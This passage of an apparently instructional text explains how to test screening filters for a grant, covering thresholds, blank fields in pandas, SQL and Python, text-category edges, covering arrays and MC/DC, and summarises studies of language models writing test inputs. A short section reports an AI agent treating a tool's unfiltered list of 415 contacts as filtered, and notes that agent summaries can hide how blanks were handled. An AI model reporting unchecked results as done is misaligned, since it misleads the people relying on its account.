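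The same limitation can let through values that are slightly too high. EvilTester's *What is boundary value analysis* (2019) describes entering 100.0000000000000001 in a web form with a limit of 100. Chrome and Firefox reported the number as valid. The closest value the usual floating-point format can hold is 100, so the excess is lost before any comparison. Experience doesn't need to be recorded to sixteen decimal places, but a calculated score or ratio can differ from its threshold by that little.

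Mistakes with units cause much larger errors. If the application form asks for months and the filter reads the number as years, an applicant with 3 months of experience appears to have 3 years. The tester again has to start from what the applicant enters, so for a two-year threshold the boundary records have 23 and 24 months. If the conversion is missing, the filter wrongly accepts the record with 23.

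Time zones can move a date by a day. Midnight at the start of 1 September in London is 11 p.m. on 31 August in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many systems use for storage. If the closing date went through that conversion, the filter would count one fewer complete day for every applicant. The applicant born on 1 September 2008 would have 6,573 days instead of 6,574. D1 would mask this error, because 6,573 divided by 365 still gives 18. Repairing D1 could then make the same applicant wrongly fail. The tester should run all the boundary records again after each repair, not only the one that failed. A rule about when applications arrive needs test records just before and after midnight, including one from another time zone.

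### Thresholds that depend on another field

The grant's experience threshold is 2 years for applicants with a bachelor's degree and 5 years for those without one. The tester needs a pair of records for each threshold, with 1.9 and 2.0 years of experience for the first and 4.9 and 5.0 years for the second. The filter handles the second pair correctly if the applicants are adults who live in the district.

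Some thresholds vary continuously with another field. The ISTQB syllabus gives the example of people taller than 1.29 metres whose weight divided by the square of their height is at least 30. In a trial with that criterion, the weight threshold is 67.5 kg at a height of 1.50 metres and 120 kg at 2.00 metres.

When an income limit depends on household size, testing a pair of records around the limit for only one household size can miss an error. Suppose a programme accepts household incomes of up to £12,000, plus £4,000 for each person after the first, but the code adds only £3,000 per person. For someone living alone, both limits are £12,000, so tests on single people find nothing wrong. For a household of six, the correct limit is £32,000 but the code's limit is £27,000, so a test record with an income of £32,000 exposes the fault when the code rejects it.

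If the code added £5,000 per person instead, this on point would pass. The tester would need an off point, such as a household of three with £20,001, which is £1 over the correct limit but under the code's limit of £22,000. For a border that depends on two fields, SWEN90006 recommends two on points as far apart as possible and an off point close to the border, about halfway between them. For one that depends on three fields, the course notes use three on points and one off point.

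### Right outcomes for the wrong reason

A record can sit exactly on a faulty threshold and still get the right outcome. Hierons, in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, uses the term *coincidental correctness* for expected output that a program produces for the wrong reason. In his example, a company sells water and electricity, and customers who buy at least *b* units of water get 20% off their electricity. With *w* units of water at price *c*₁ and *e* units of electricity at price *c*₂, the two possible bills are:

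- without the discount: *c*₁*w* + *c*₂*e*
- with the discount: *c*₁*w* + 0.8*c*₂*e*

The two bills differ by 0.2*c*₂*e*. A tester might choose a customer at the threshold, who buys exactly *b* units of water, but no electricity. Then *e* is 0 and the bills are the same, so the test would pass no matter how much water the code required.

Screening filters are especially prone to this because they have so few possible outcomes. Suppose the tester checks applicants from outside the district with 1.9 and 2.0 years of experience. The filter should reject both, and it does, so the tester doesn't notice D2. Likewise, the 5-year threshold makes no difference for an applicant with a bachelor's degree, whom the filter should accept with either 4.9 or 5.0 years.

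Hierons calls an input *distinguishing* if the rules on the two sides of the border would give it different outputs. For a yes-or-no filter, the tester can check this in the decision table before running anything. If both records in a boundary pair have the same expected outcome, the pair can't test that threshold. The tester can avoid this by starting with an applicant who meets every other condition and changing only the field under test. The 17-year-olds in the D1 table therefore have a degree and 4 years of experience. Few such people would apply, but the age rule has to be the only reason for rejecting them.

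When a filter calculates a score or an amount of money, rounding can hide the difference between results on either side of a threshold. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1% of each trade, with a minimum of €1, and rounds to the nearest cent. At €100.00 and €100.01, both the minimum and the percentage give a fee of €1.00. The tester therefore has to check the threshold with amounts further from it, the nearest being €99.49, where 1% would round to €0.99, and €100.50, where it rounds to €1.01.

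### Boundary records written by language models

A tester can ask a language model to choose the records. In *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025) tried this with GPT-4o on eight small C and C++ programs. One calculated the next day's date, one classified triangles, and one was an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 12 inputs. The researchers made 207 faulty copies of the programs by hand, with at least one copy of each program. Each copy, known as a *mutant*, had one fault, such as a number that was off by one or a wrong comparison operator.

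The researchers gave GPT-4o the original code and one of four prompts. Each prompt requested either boundary values or simply test inputs, and either set the number at 50 or left it open. They ran every prompt three times on each program. They also tested random inputs, a machine-learning method for finding boundaries, and Klee, a tool that works out inputs to reach different paths through a program. The table shows the average share of mutants that each method detected.

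| Source of the inputs | Next-date program | Collision-avoidance program | All eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 boundary values | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, 50 test inputs | 90% | 45% | 82% |
| Random, 50 inputs | 58% | 29% | 48% |
| Machine-learning method, 50 inputs | 70% | 5% | 69% |
| Klee, number of inputs varied | 90% | 100% | 76% |

GPT-4o's inputs were much better than random ones, but asking for boundary values made little difference. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts with and without that request when they asked for 50 inputs. When they left the number of inputs open, the boundary prompt did better on only three of the eight programs. They also found that GPT-4o missed some boundaries when asked for them and included some when not asked.

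This seems to conflict with Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, in which an instruction to test edge cases helped a great deal. The results probably differ because their tester was given only a short request, while GPT-4o was given code that contained the thresholds. But if screening code lacks a condition that the specification requires, the model has no threshold for that condition from which to choose records. Giving the model the numbered rules instead avoids this problem.

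The collision-avoidance result is the most relevant to screening, because a filter also combines many fields. When GPT-4o could choose the number of inputs, it wrote 3 to 8 boundary inputs, which detected 12% to 25% of the mutants. Klee detected all of them, but with 1,290 inputs.

The detection rates may be too high for a tester who sees only who was selected, because Guo and colleagues counted a mutant as detected if any input made it follow a different path from the original program, even if the final output was the same. The study also didn't ask GPT-4o, which is now an old model, for expected outcomes.

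*Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) examined whether a language model can explain a boundary, where similar inputs produce different outputs. Twenty-seven software professionals saw 20 such pairs of inputs, each with a short explanation by GPT-4.1. The pairs came from four functions, including one that created calendar dates and one that calculated body mass index. The participants rated each explanation for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness without knowing that a model had written it. Of all ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% negative.

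One explanation for the date function was a hallucination, meaning the model had made something up. These experienced readers gave it a median rating of 2 out of 5 for usefulness but 3, the neutral midpoint, for correctness, so many of them did not clearly recognise a false statement about a date as wrong. A tester who uses a model to choose records near an age limit should still count the days separately.

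## Missing fields and category edges

Boundary values test a filter on both sides of a number or date, but they don't test what happens when an applicant leaves the question blank. Unless the code has a rule for blanks, the outcome depends on how the programming language compares a missing value with a number, which varies between languages. The grant programme requires every application with a blank in conditions (a) to (d) to be referred. A filter condition can't produce this third outcome of the decision table in any language, because it can only let a record through or keep it out.

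### How a blank passes through a comparison

By default, pandas stores a blank number as `NaN` and a blank date as `NaT`. According to the official documentation page *Working with missing data*, comparisons with `NaN` return False, so an applicant with a blank in `years` fails both `years > 2` and `years <= 2`. The exception is `!=`, which returns True because `NaN` counts as different from everything, including another `NaN`. So `district == "Yes"` excludes an applicant whose district field is blank, but `district != "No"` lets the same person through. Text columns in pandas 3.0 also use `NaN`. *PDEP-14* (Van den Bossche, 2024), the design document for the new text type, chose it for consistency with other columns.

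Programmers can instead use pandas' *nullable* types, where a blank is `NA`, meaning an unknown value. Comparing `NA` with anything gives `NA`. Pandas combines such results using *three-valued logic*, whose values are True, False and unknown. The result is unknown only if the missing value could change it. `False & NA` is False because one failed condition is enough, and `True | NA` is True because one fulfilled alternative is enough. `True & NA` stays `NA`. According to pandas' *Nullable Boolean data type*, `NA` counts as False when code uses a column of these results to select rows, so an applicant whose result is `NA` drops out at that step. A Python `if` statement raises an error when it meets `NA`.

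SQL follows the same three-valued logic. It represents a missing value as `NULL`. A `WHERE` clause keeps only the rows for which the condition is true and drops those for which it is false or unknown, without warning.

In plain Python, a missing value is usually `None`, and `None >= 18` stops the program with an error. The release notes for Python 3.0, quoted in a reply to a forum question by Attila O., list `0 > None` among the comparisons that no longer work. In Python 2, `None` counted as smaller than any other value, so a blank age would have failed `age >= 18` without an error. In *python 3 niggle*, a Python-Dev mailing-list discussion of this change, one participant argued that programmers sometimes haven't thought about how to treat a missing value, and that Python shouldn't silently choose for them.

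Only ordering comparisons raise this error. `None == "Yes"` is False, so a blank district leads to a rejection without an error. Python also stops checking conditions joined by `and` at the first one that fails, so it never reaches a blank in `years` if the applicant is 17.

These rules matter because programmers can write the same criterion as "keep applicants aged 18 or over" or "drop applicants under 18". The two give the same result when an applicant's age is known. The table shows what happens when it is blank.

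| | Keep if `age >= 18` | Keep if not (`age < 18`) | Delete if `age < 18` |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas, default types | out | in | in |
| pandas, nullable types | out | out | in |
| SQL | out | out | in |
| Plain Python | error | error | error |

With pandas' default types, `age < 18` is False for a blank age, and "not" turns that into True. With nullable types and in SQL, the comparison is unknown, and negating it still gives unknown. If the code instead deletes rows where `age < 18`, a row with a blank age doesn't match and stays in the table. An agent could fairly summarise any of these versions as "applicants under 18 were excluded", so a reader can't tell from the summary what happened to the blanks.

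### D3: blanks in the grant filter

Each applicant below is an adult who lives in the district, holds a bachelor's degree and has no gap in their work history, except that one of these fields is blank.

| Blank field | Years of experience | Expected outcome | Executed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| date of birth | 4 | refer | reject |
| district | 4 | refer | reject |
| years | – | refer | reject |
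| degree | 4 | refer | reject |
| degree | 5 | refer | admit |
| gap months | 4 | admit | admit |

This is departure D3. When `years` is blank, `years > 2` is False, which makes the whole chain joined by `&` False. The alternative, `years >= 5`, is also False, so the filter rejects an applicant who may have ten years of experience and skipped a question. When the degree is blank, `isin` returns False because a missing value is not one of the three listed words. The filter then rejects an applicant with 4 years' experience but admits one with 5, because `years >= 5` is True. Admitting the applicant is also a departure, because any blank should lead to referral. A tester who tried a blank degree only with 4 years' experience might conclude that the filter always rejects blanks.

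The blank in `gap_months` passes because the code negates the test. `gap_months > 12` is False for the blank, `~` turns it into True, and the applicant stays in. This is the right outcome, since the specification doesn't mention gaps, but it depends on the data type. If an earlier line of code converts the table to nullable types, `gap_months > 12` gives `NA`, `~` leaves it as `NA`, and the filter rejects the applicant. The same three lines translated into SQL would also reject the applicant. A test that passes on one version of the table therefore has to run again if the types change.

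Nullable types may look like a way to repair D3, because the code could refer every applicant whose result is `NA`. That would still not follow the specification. A 17-year-old with a blank district and 4 years' experience gets `False & NA`, which is False, so the code would reject this applicant instead of referring them. The applicant with 5 years' experience and a blank degree would still get in. Three-valued logic in effect refers people only when the blank could change the result, which would be a sensible policy, but not the one the officer chose. To follow the decision table, the code has to look for blanks before it checks anything else:

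```python
refer = df[["dob", "district", "years", "degree"]].isna().any(axis=1)
```

`isna` marks each missing value, and `any(axis=1)` returns True for every row that has at least one. The code then has to exclude these rows from both the admitted and the rejected applicants.

### Blanks that disappear before the filter runs

Even that line works only if the blanks are still there when it runs. Programs usually clean a table before filtering it, and several common cleaning steps replace missing values.

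Adding fields together can hide a missing value. Suppose the form has separate fields for experience in two jobs, and an applicant enters 3 years for the first and leaves the second blank. The expression `job1 + job2` gives `NaN`, but pandas' `sum` function treats missing values as zero and gives 3. If both fields are blank, `sum` gives 0, so the applicant looks like someone with no experience. The pandas documentation also covers functions that fill blanks deliberately. For example, one can fill a blank with the column's average, which gives the applicant the average experience of those who answered, and another can copy the last known value above, which gives them a different applicant's experience.

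Converting a column to text can have the same effect. According to the pandas migration guide, `astype(str)` turned a missing value into the text "nan" before version 3.0. `isna` returns `False` for that text, so the code would reject an applicant with a blank degree and 4 years' experience. Version 3.0 keeps the value missing, so the same code refers the applicant for a second look.

A blank can also change the outcome for other applicants. pandas stores a column of whole numbers as decimal numbers if even one value is missing. Suppose the degree column contains codes, with 3 for a bachelor's degree, and the filter converts each code to text and checks whether the text equals "3". If one applicant leaves the field blank, everyone else's 3 becomes "3.0", and the filter no longer matches any bachelor's degree. To catch this, the tester can run the filter on an ordinary applicant's record twice,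 once alone and once in a table with a record whose degree field is blank.

The opposite mistake is to treat an answer as a blank. By default, recent versions of pandas treat certain words in a CSV file, including "None", as missing values. An applicant who chose "None" from a list of degrees then appears to have skipped the question, and a filter that refers applicants with blank answers will refer this person instead of applying the rules for people without a degree. As with rounding, the tester should put the blanks and unusual words in the original file to catch these mistakes.

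### The category-partition method

Text fields have no smallest step between values, so the tester needs another way to find the edges. Thomas Ostrand and Marc Balcer published one in 1988, the *category-partition method*. For each program input, and for anything in the program's environment that can affect the result, the tester lists the properties that might matter, which Ostrand and Balcer call categories. Categories for the degree field include whether there is an answer, how the applicant wrote it, and how many degrees it names. Categories for the environment include the pandas version and whether other rows contain blanks.

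The tester then divides each category into *choices*, which are like the groups in equivalence partitioning, and notes which choices can't occur together. For example, a blank field can't also contain a misspelling. Each test combines one choice from every category that applies. To keep the number of tests manageable, the tester can mark unusual choices as special cases or errors, which are then tested once instead of in every combination.

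Here are some choices for the degree field. Every applicant is an adult who lives in the district and has 4 years of experience and no gap.

| Edge | Value in the degree field | Expected outcome | Executed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Batchelor" | admit | reject |
| Letter case | "bachelor" | admit | reject |
| Spaces | "Bachelor" with a space after it | admit | reject |
| Synonym | "BSc" | admit | reject |
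| Retired code | "B", from an older form that used it for a bachelor's degree | admit | reject |
| Several values | "Bachelor; Master" | admit | reject |
| "Other" | "Other", with "BSc" in a notes field | ask the officer | reject |
| Text that means blank | "not known" | refer, if it counts as missing | reject |
| Near miss | "Bachelor, not completed" | reject | reject |

The filter rejects all nine applicants because `isin` requires the whole text to match "Bachelor", "Master" or "Doctorate" exactly. Rejecting "BSc" is departure D4, because a BSc is a bachelor's degree and the applicant should be admitted under row 6 of the decision table. The filter also rejects someone who wrote "PhD", even though the criterion is a bachelor's degree or higher. The district condition has the same weakness, since it accepts "Yes" but not "yes" or "Y".

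If the nine applicants had 5 or more years of experience, the last condition in the second line would let them all in, which would hide D4.

Repairs to D4 need to be tested with records on both sides of the edge, as numeric thresholds do. Removing spaces and ignoring letter case fixes the second and third rows but not the synonyms. Searching for "bachelor" anywhere in the text accepts "Bachelor of Science", but it also accepts "Bachelor, not completed", which the original code correctly rejected. A list that assigns each known wording to a level of education avoids both problems, but only for wordings on the list. The specification requires referral for missing fields but not for unfamiliar answers, so the officer has to decide what should happen to an applicant whose foreign degree isn't on the list.

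Real data can contain values that a tester wouldn't think to invent. `df.degree.value_counts(dropna=False)` lists each distinct value in the column, including blanks, with its count. Any value that the filter's conditions don't mention is worth a test record. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) uses 415 invented contacts modelled on the records of a small Hong Kong asset manager. An agent had to email current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. The consent field could contain "yes", "no", a blank or "verbal - to confirm". In the default version, 120 records met all three conditions, and another 40 belonged to current professional clients with blank or verbal consent. A filter that accepts only "yes" leaves out those 40, while one that excludes only "no" includes them.

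Some edge cases in this dataset involve more than one field or row. For 22 contacts, the field for professional-investor status was blank, and the only evidence of that status was in the notes. Fifteen email addresses appeared twice with conflicting information. In ten runs without any pressure to reach more people, the agent filtered on all three conditions from its first query, yet one to five contacts in each run could not count as eligible because a duplicate record contradicted the first. A test that checks one row at a time can't find this problem, so the tester needs a pair of records for the same person and a rule for which one to believe.

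### A field name that matches nothing

Code can also use the wrong field name. In pandas, code that asks for `df.qualification` in a table whose column is called `degree` stops with an error. Other tools don't always do this. In trial runs for Voroshilov's study, the simulated search tool that the agent used to retrieve contacts ignored field names it didn't recognise. A query with a misspelled name therefore returned all 415 contacts, and the agent treated them as filtered. The same tool returned an empty list when it didn't recognise the form of a query, which made it look as if nobody matched even when the query was reasonable.

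Voroshilov found these faults by looking for them and discarded the affected trial runs before the main study. He then made the tool report such errors and wrote 15 checks that had to pass before each run. The case comes from one researcher's test environment with invented people, so it can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur in working systems. It does show that neither the agent nor its description of the selection can reveal that the tool never applied a condition.

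Two records are enough to test whether a tool catches a misspelled field name. The tester creates one record for a person who meets the condition and one for a person who doesn't, then runs the query twice, first with the correct field name and then with a misspelled one. The second run should give an error. If it returns both people, the tool ignores unknown names, and if it returns neither, the tool probably treats the field as blank for everyone. Plain Python code that reads fields with `record.get("qualification")` treats a misspelled field as blank, because `get` returns `None` for a name that doesn't exist.

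Some systems check names and values before they run anything. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which programmers declare each table's columns, their types, whether blanks are allowed and which values can occur. The system stops with an error if a column is missing or unknown. In one example, a column of ticket classes changes from the number 1 to the word "First". In pandas, a filter that looked for the number would silently reject everyone in first class, whereas the declared type produces an error. For the grant, declaring a list of permitted degrees would make "BSc" produce an error instead of a silent rejection.

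Montana and colleagues describe their own company's product and don't measure how many mistakes it prevents. Such declarations can also be wrong in the same way a filter can. If the agent that wrote the grant filter also declared that the experience column may contain blanks, the system would accept the table and D3 would remain.

### Leaving the edges to a model

If a tester asks a language model to write all these records, the evidence suggests that blanks are among the cases it is most likely to leave out. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models, each prompted in four ways, wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Their method, BlindSpotEval, draws on boundary-value analysis and the category-partition method. For each input of a function, it lists values that a thorough test should try, based on the input's type and the comparisons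 in the code, and then checks whether the model's test used them.

Only 10,329 of the tests ran successfully and could be scored. The table shows how often these tests included each kind of value where it applied.

| Kind of value | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Missing (`null`) | 34.8% |
| Negative number | 23.8% |
| Empty text or list | 38.8% |
| True | 93.1% |
| False | 93.8% |
| Text different from one named in the code | 100% |

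The first three kinds made up about three-quarters of the values the tests should have included. Models did well where the type or the code made the alternatives obvious, and poorly where they had to produce an unusual input without such cues. This suggests they would do poorly on code like the grant filter, which contains nothing to indicate that a field might be blank.

A second measurement relates closely to unlisted categories. Java programs can choose what to do by comparing a value with a list of cases, with a "default" for anything not on the list. When Shi and colleagues disabled these defaults, the tests detected the change only about 31% of the time. In screening code, a degree entered as "BSc" is one such unlisted value.

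Some of the figures are low partly because of how the analysis measured coverage. It could not determine 29.3% of the values that the tests passed to the functions and did not count these toward coverage, so the true coverage may be higher. It also expected a `null` test for every input that could technically be `null`, even if that could not happen in practice. The percentages don't apply directly to tests of a pandas filter, because the functions were in Java and the models saw the code without a separate specification. But negative and empty inputs were also among the least covered when two of the models wrote tests for 700 simpler functions, so the weakness is not limited to difficult programs.

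Coverage of missing values depended considerably on the prompt. GPT-5.4 covered 33% of the `null` cases when it wrote tests directly, 66% when it first planned the inputs and cases, and 69% when it also received feedback on deliberate faults that its tests had missed. Gemma-4-31B, the weakest of the three models with complete results, rose only from 22% to 34%. Even the best result left almost a third of these cases untested.

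To test how a screening filter handles blanks, the tester can use a short loop rather than rely on the model to include them. The loop takes one applicant who should be admitted and blanks each field in turn, producing a record for every field in the table, including those the specification doesn't mention. For wording, the tester can draw up a similar grid, with the fields as rows and the edges from the degree table as columns, and ask the model to fill in the cells, so that any gaps are easy to see. Models are probably more useful here, because a loop can't come up with the many ways to write "bachelor's degree". The expected outcomes should still come from the decision table. Shi and colleagues had to exclude 623 tests because their expected results contradicted the original function, even though the models had been given its code.

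## Testing criteria in combination

Single-field tests, which change one answer of an applicant who should get in, check each condition of the grant filter but can miss mistakes in how the code joins the conditions. In the specification, the "or" covers only two of them: an applicant needs a degree or 5 years' experience, and must meet the age, residence and 2-year conditions in either case. The filter's second line has no brackets to keep those two together:

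```python
(age >= 18) & (df.district == "Yes") & (df.years > 2) & df.degree.isin([...]) | (df.years >= 5)
```

Python evaluates `&` before `|`, just as arithmetic puts multiplication before addition. The filter therefore admits anyone who meets all four conditions before the `|`, and also anyone with 5 years of experience, whatever their age or address (departure D5).

### The 24 combinations

The tester can find every applicant affected by D5 by running all 24 combinations in the decision table. Using 1, 3 and 6 years for the three bands of experience keeps D2 from affecting the results. No applicant has a blank field or a gap in their work history. Each cell shows the expected outcome and notes where the filter's outcome differs.

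| Experience and degree | Adult, in district | Adult, outside | Under 18, in district | Under 18, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, no degree | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 1 year, degree | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 3 years, no degree | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 3 years, degree | admit | reject | reject | reject |
| 6 years, no degree | admit | reject (filter admits) | reject (filter admits) | reject (filter admits) |
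| 6 years, degree | admit | reject (filter admits) | reject (filter admits) | reject (filter admits) |

The specification admits 3 of the combinations and the filter admits 9, so they disagree on 6.

Suppose the tester starts with an adult in the district who has a degree and 3 years' experience. The code correctly rejects the applicant if the tester changes the age, residence or degree, or lowers the experience to 1 year. It correctly admits the applicant if the tester raises the experience to 6 years. All six records, including the original, pass the test. If the starting applicant has 6 years' experience instead, changing the age or residence exposes D5. Almost no 17-year-olds have 6 years of relevant experience, but some applicants from outside the district probably do.

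Kuhn (1998), in *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, calls this type of mistake an *associative shift fault*, in which *x* AND (*y* OR *z*) becomes *x* AND *y* OR *z*. He finds the inputs that reveal a fault by looking for cases where the correct and faulty expressions give different results. For D5, the expressions agree on everyone with less than 5 years' experience. The code admits everyone with 5 years or more, while the specification still requires the right age and residence. In that group, the expressions disagree on three of the four combinations of age and residence. Each combination can occur with or without a degree, which gives the six cells in the table. In the experimental data that Kuhn reviewed, tests detected associative shift faults less often than the other four types, although the differences were small.

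### When to run every combination

A computer can run 24 records in an instant. If each field may also be missing, the number rises to 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108, which is still quick to run. The decision table refers every applicant with a blank field, so the expected outcome for 84 of the 108 records is referral. The executed filter gets 90 of the 108 wrong. It rejects 65 of the applicants with a blank field and admits the other 19, and it also makes the six mistakes in the table above.

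If a record has 20 fields with 4 possible values each, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Running them all at a million records a second would take nearly 13 days, and each would also need an expected outcome, so the tester has to choose a small share of them.

### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a table of tests that includes every combination of values for any *t* fields. The number *t* is the array's *strength*, and testing with an array of strength 2 is called *pairwise* testing. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) has an example with four settings (browser, operating system, connection and printer) that can each take three values. Nine tests cover every pair of values, while testing all combinations would take 81. If all nine pass, any remaining fault must involve at least three of the settings.

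For the grant, six records cover every pair.

| Age | In district | Years of experience | Degree | Expected outcome | Executed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | No | 1 | No | reject | reject |
| 17 | Yes | 1 | Yes | reject | reject |
| adult | Yes | 3 | Yes | admit | admit |
| 17 | No | 3 | No | reject | reject |
| adult | Yes | 6 | No | admit | admit |
| 17 | No | 6 | Yes | reject | admit |

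The last record exposes D5. Any other pairwise array would too, because it must include someone aged 17 with 6 years' experience.

But a filter that ignored degrees would pass all six tests. Of the 24 combinations, only an adult in the district with 3 years' experience and no degree reveals that fault, and the array doesn't include that applicant. Even a 12-record array that covers every combination of three fields can omit it. The single-field tests include this applicant but missed D5, so neither method can replace the other.

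Covering arrays grow slowly with the number of fields but quickly with the number of values per field. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the size of an array that covers all combinations of *t* fields is proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n* for *n* fields with *v* values each. NIST recommends keeping *v* below about 10 and reports building arrays for more than 2,000 fields. For 20 fields of 4 values, an array needs at least 4² = 16 tests to cover all pairs and at least 4⁴ = 256 to cover all combinations of four fields. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists PICT and NIST's ACTS among the tools that generate these arrays.

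Blanks need separate treatment in a large array. If one of each field's four values is a blank and it appears in a quarter of the rows, only about 0.3% of the rows will have no blank in any of the 20 fields. Under a rule like the grant's, nearly every record would then test only referral. The tester can avoid this by building the array from complete records and adding a few with blanks afterwards.

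### How many fields real failures involve

The case for small arrays rests on studies of past failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system, and compared the results with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex of those failures needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

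Testing pairs was less effective elsewhere. On planning software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it detected over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report detection rates from 50% to 97% across studies. Slides by SBA Research (2019) show ten sets of failure data, and still no failure involved more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six fields, but notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

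These figures describe failures that somebody noticed and reported. The recall study left out 233 of 342 cases because the records contained too little detail. A filter that wrongly rejects a few people may never be reported.

Results are less favourable for deliberately inserted faults. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) tested arrays of strength 2, 3 and 4 on train-control programs containing such faults, and the arrays detected 52%, 57% and 60% of them on average. This may be partly because these programs depend on timing and earlier events, which a screening filter usually doesn't.

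A limit of six may be too low for screening code. If a clinical trial has 15 criteria joined by "and", and the code leaves one out, only a patient who fails that criterion and meets the other 14 will reveal the fault. An array of strength 6 may not contain such a patient. The tester can create one by taking a patient who qualifies and changing a single answer so that the patient fails that criterion.

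### Modified condition/decision coverage

Aviation uses a standard based on such single changes, called *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). A NASA tutorial (2001) explains it for the most safety-critical aircraft software. A *decision* is a whole expression, such as the filter's second line, and a *condition* is a part of it with no "and" or "or". For each condition, the tester needs two records that differ only in that condition and lead to different outcomes. Pairs can share records, so testing *n* conditions generally takes at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ for all combinations. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC where running all combinations isn't practical.

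The grant has five conditions, because 2 years and 5 years of experience count separately. Testing them therefore requires at least six records, and the table has two more for comparison.

| Record | Age | In district | Years of experience | Degree | Expected outcome | Executed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | Yes | 3 | Yes | admit | admit |
| 2 | 17 | Yes | 3 | Yes | reject | reject |
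| 3 | adult | No | 3 | Yes | reject | reject |
| 4 | adult | Yes | 1 | Yes | reject | reject |
| 5 | adult | Yes | 3 | No | reject | reject |
| 6 | adult | Yes | 6 | No | admit | admit |
| 7 | 17 | Yes | 6 | No | reject | admit |
| 8 | adult | No | 6 | No | reject | admit |

Records 1 to 6 satisfy MC/DC. Comparing record 1 with each of records 2 to 5 shows the effect of age, residence, the 2-year minimum and the degree. Comparing records 5 and 6 shows the effect of 5 years' experience. These six records satisfy MC/DC for both the specification and the faulty code, and the filter classifies all six correctly. A tester could therefore report full coverage and no failures with D5 still in the code.

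Replacing records 2 and 3 with 7 and 8 also gives six records that satisfy MC/DC for the specification, and this set exposes D5 twice. The standard has no rule for choosing between the sets. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (Chilenski, 2001) found that MC/DC is highly likely to detect errors for the number of tests it needs, but isn't guaranteed to find them all. For screening criteria, the tester can repeat each single change for every route to admission. The grant has two routes, a degree or 5 years' experience, so all eight records are worth running.

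Some conditions can't always change separately. Going from 6 years' experience to 1 changes the answers to both "at least 5?" and "at least 2?", so the tester goes from 6 to 3 and then from 3 to 1, changing one answer at a time. If the same condition appears twice in an expression, both copies always change together. For example, a programmer could repair D5 by writing out both routes in full, which would repeat the age and residence conditions. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) cites a count in which only 70 of 20,256 decisions in aircraft software repeated a condition.

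A looser form, *masking MC/DC*, can be used in those cases. It lets other conditions change as long as they can't affect the outcome. Chilenski recommends it because it detected nearly as many errors and more sets of tests satisfy it. In theory, it can need as few as 2√*n* tests, rounded up, for *n* conditions. For 36 conditions, that is 12 tests instead of 37.

### When the outcome depends on other records

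All the tests so far use one record at a time. That suits the grant specification, whose criteria apply to each applicant separately, but many selections depend on how applicants compare with one another. Suppose the programme funds only the two eligible applicants with the highest scores. The four applicants below differ only in residence and score.

| Applicant | In district | Score | Expected outcome | Outcome if the code picks the top two first |
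|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 92 | reject | reject |
| B | Yes | 88 | admit | admit |
| C | Yes | 81 | admit | reject |
| D | Yes | 75 | reject | reject |

If the code picks the two highest scores before it checks residence, it keeps A and B, then removes A and leaves one grant unspent. Testing one record at a time can't reveal this error, because A is rejected and the others are admitted whichever step runs first.

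Testing ties requires another small set of applicants. If B scores 88 and both C and D score 81, the specification has to include a rule for who gets the second place. By default, pandas' `nlargest` function keeps whichever of the two comes first in the table. The tester can detect this by running the same applicants in reverse order and checking whether the same people get in.

A percentile also depends on who is in the table when the code calculates it. For the scores 60, 70, 80 and 90, pandas' `quantile(0.75)` gives 82.5, so a "top quarter" rule admits one person. If the table still contains four ineligible applicants with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the cut-off falls to 72.5 and the rule admits a second person. To check for this, the tester adds ineligible applicants with very low or very high scores and confirms that nobody else's outcome changes. With five scores of 50, 60, 70, 80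 and 90, the cut-off is exactly 80, so `>=` admits two people and `>` admits one. The officer has to decide whether the top quarter of five people is one person or two.

The result can also depend on whether the code removes duplicates before or after it checks eligibility. Suppose an applicant claims 3 years' experience, which is enough to qualify, then sends a correction to 1 year, which isn't. The programme counts the latest version, but if the code checks eligibility first, it discards the correction. It then finds no duplicate to remove and accepts the original. To catch this, the tester needs both versions in one table. The field used to identify duplicates matters too. When pandas' `drop_duplicates` compares email addresses, it treats blanks as equal, so it keeps only one of the applicants who left theirs blank. Two otherwise different applicants with blank addresses are enough to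 reveal this.

A *join*, which combines two tables by matching rows, can also remove applicants. Suppose staff keep their checked experience figures in a separate table. By default, pandas' `merge` drops every applicant without a match there. The specification requires applicants with a missing figure to be referred, but a later search for blanks won't find those who have been dropped. An applicant with two matching rows appears twice and could take both places in a top-two selection. A test set for this has three applicants: one with no matching row, one with one and one with two. After the run, the tester checks that each applicant's identifier appears exactly once among the admitted, rejected and referred.

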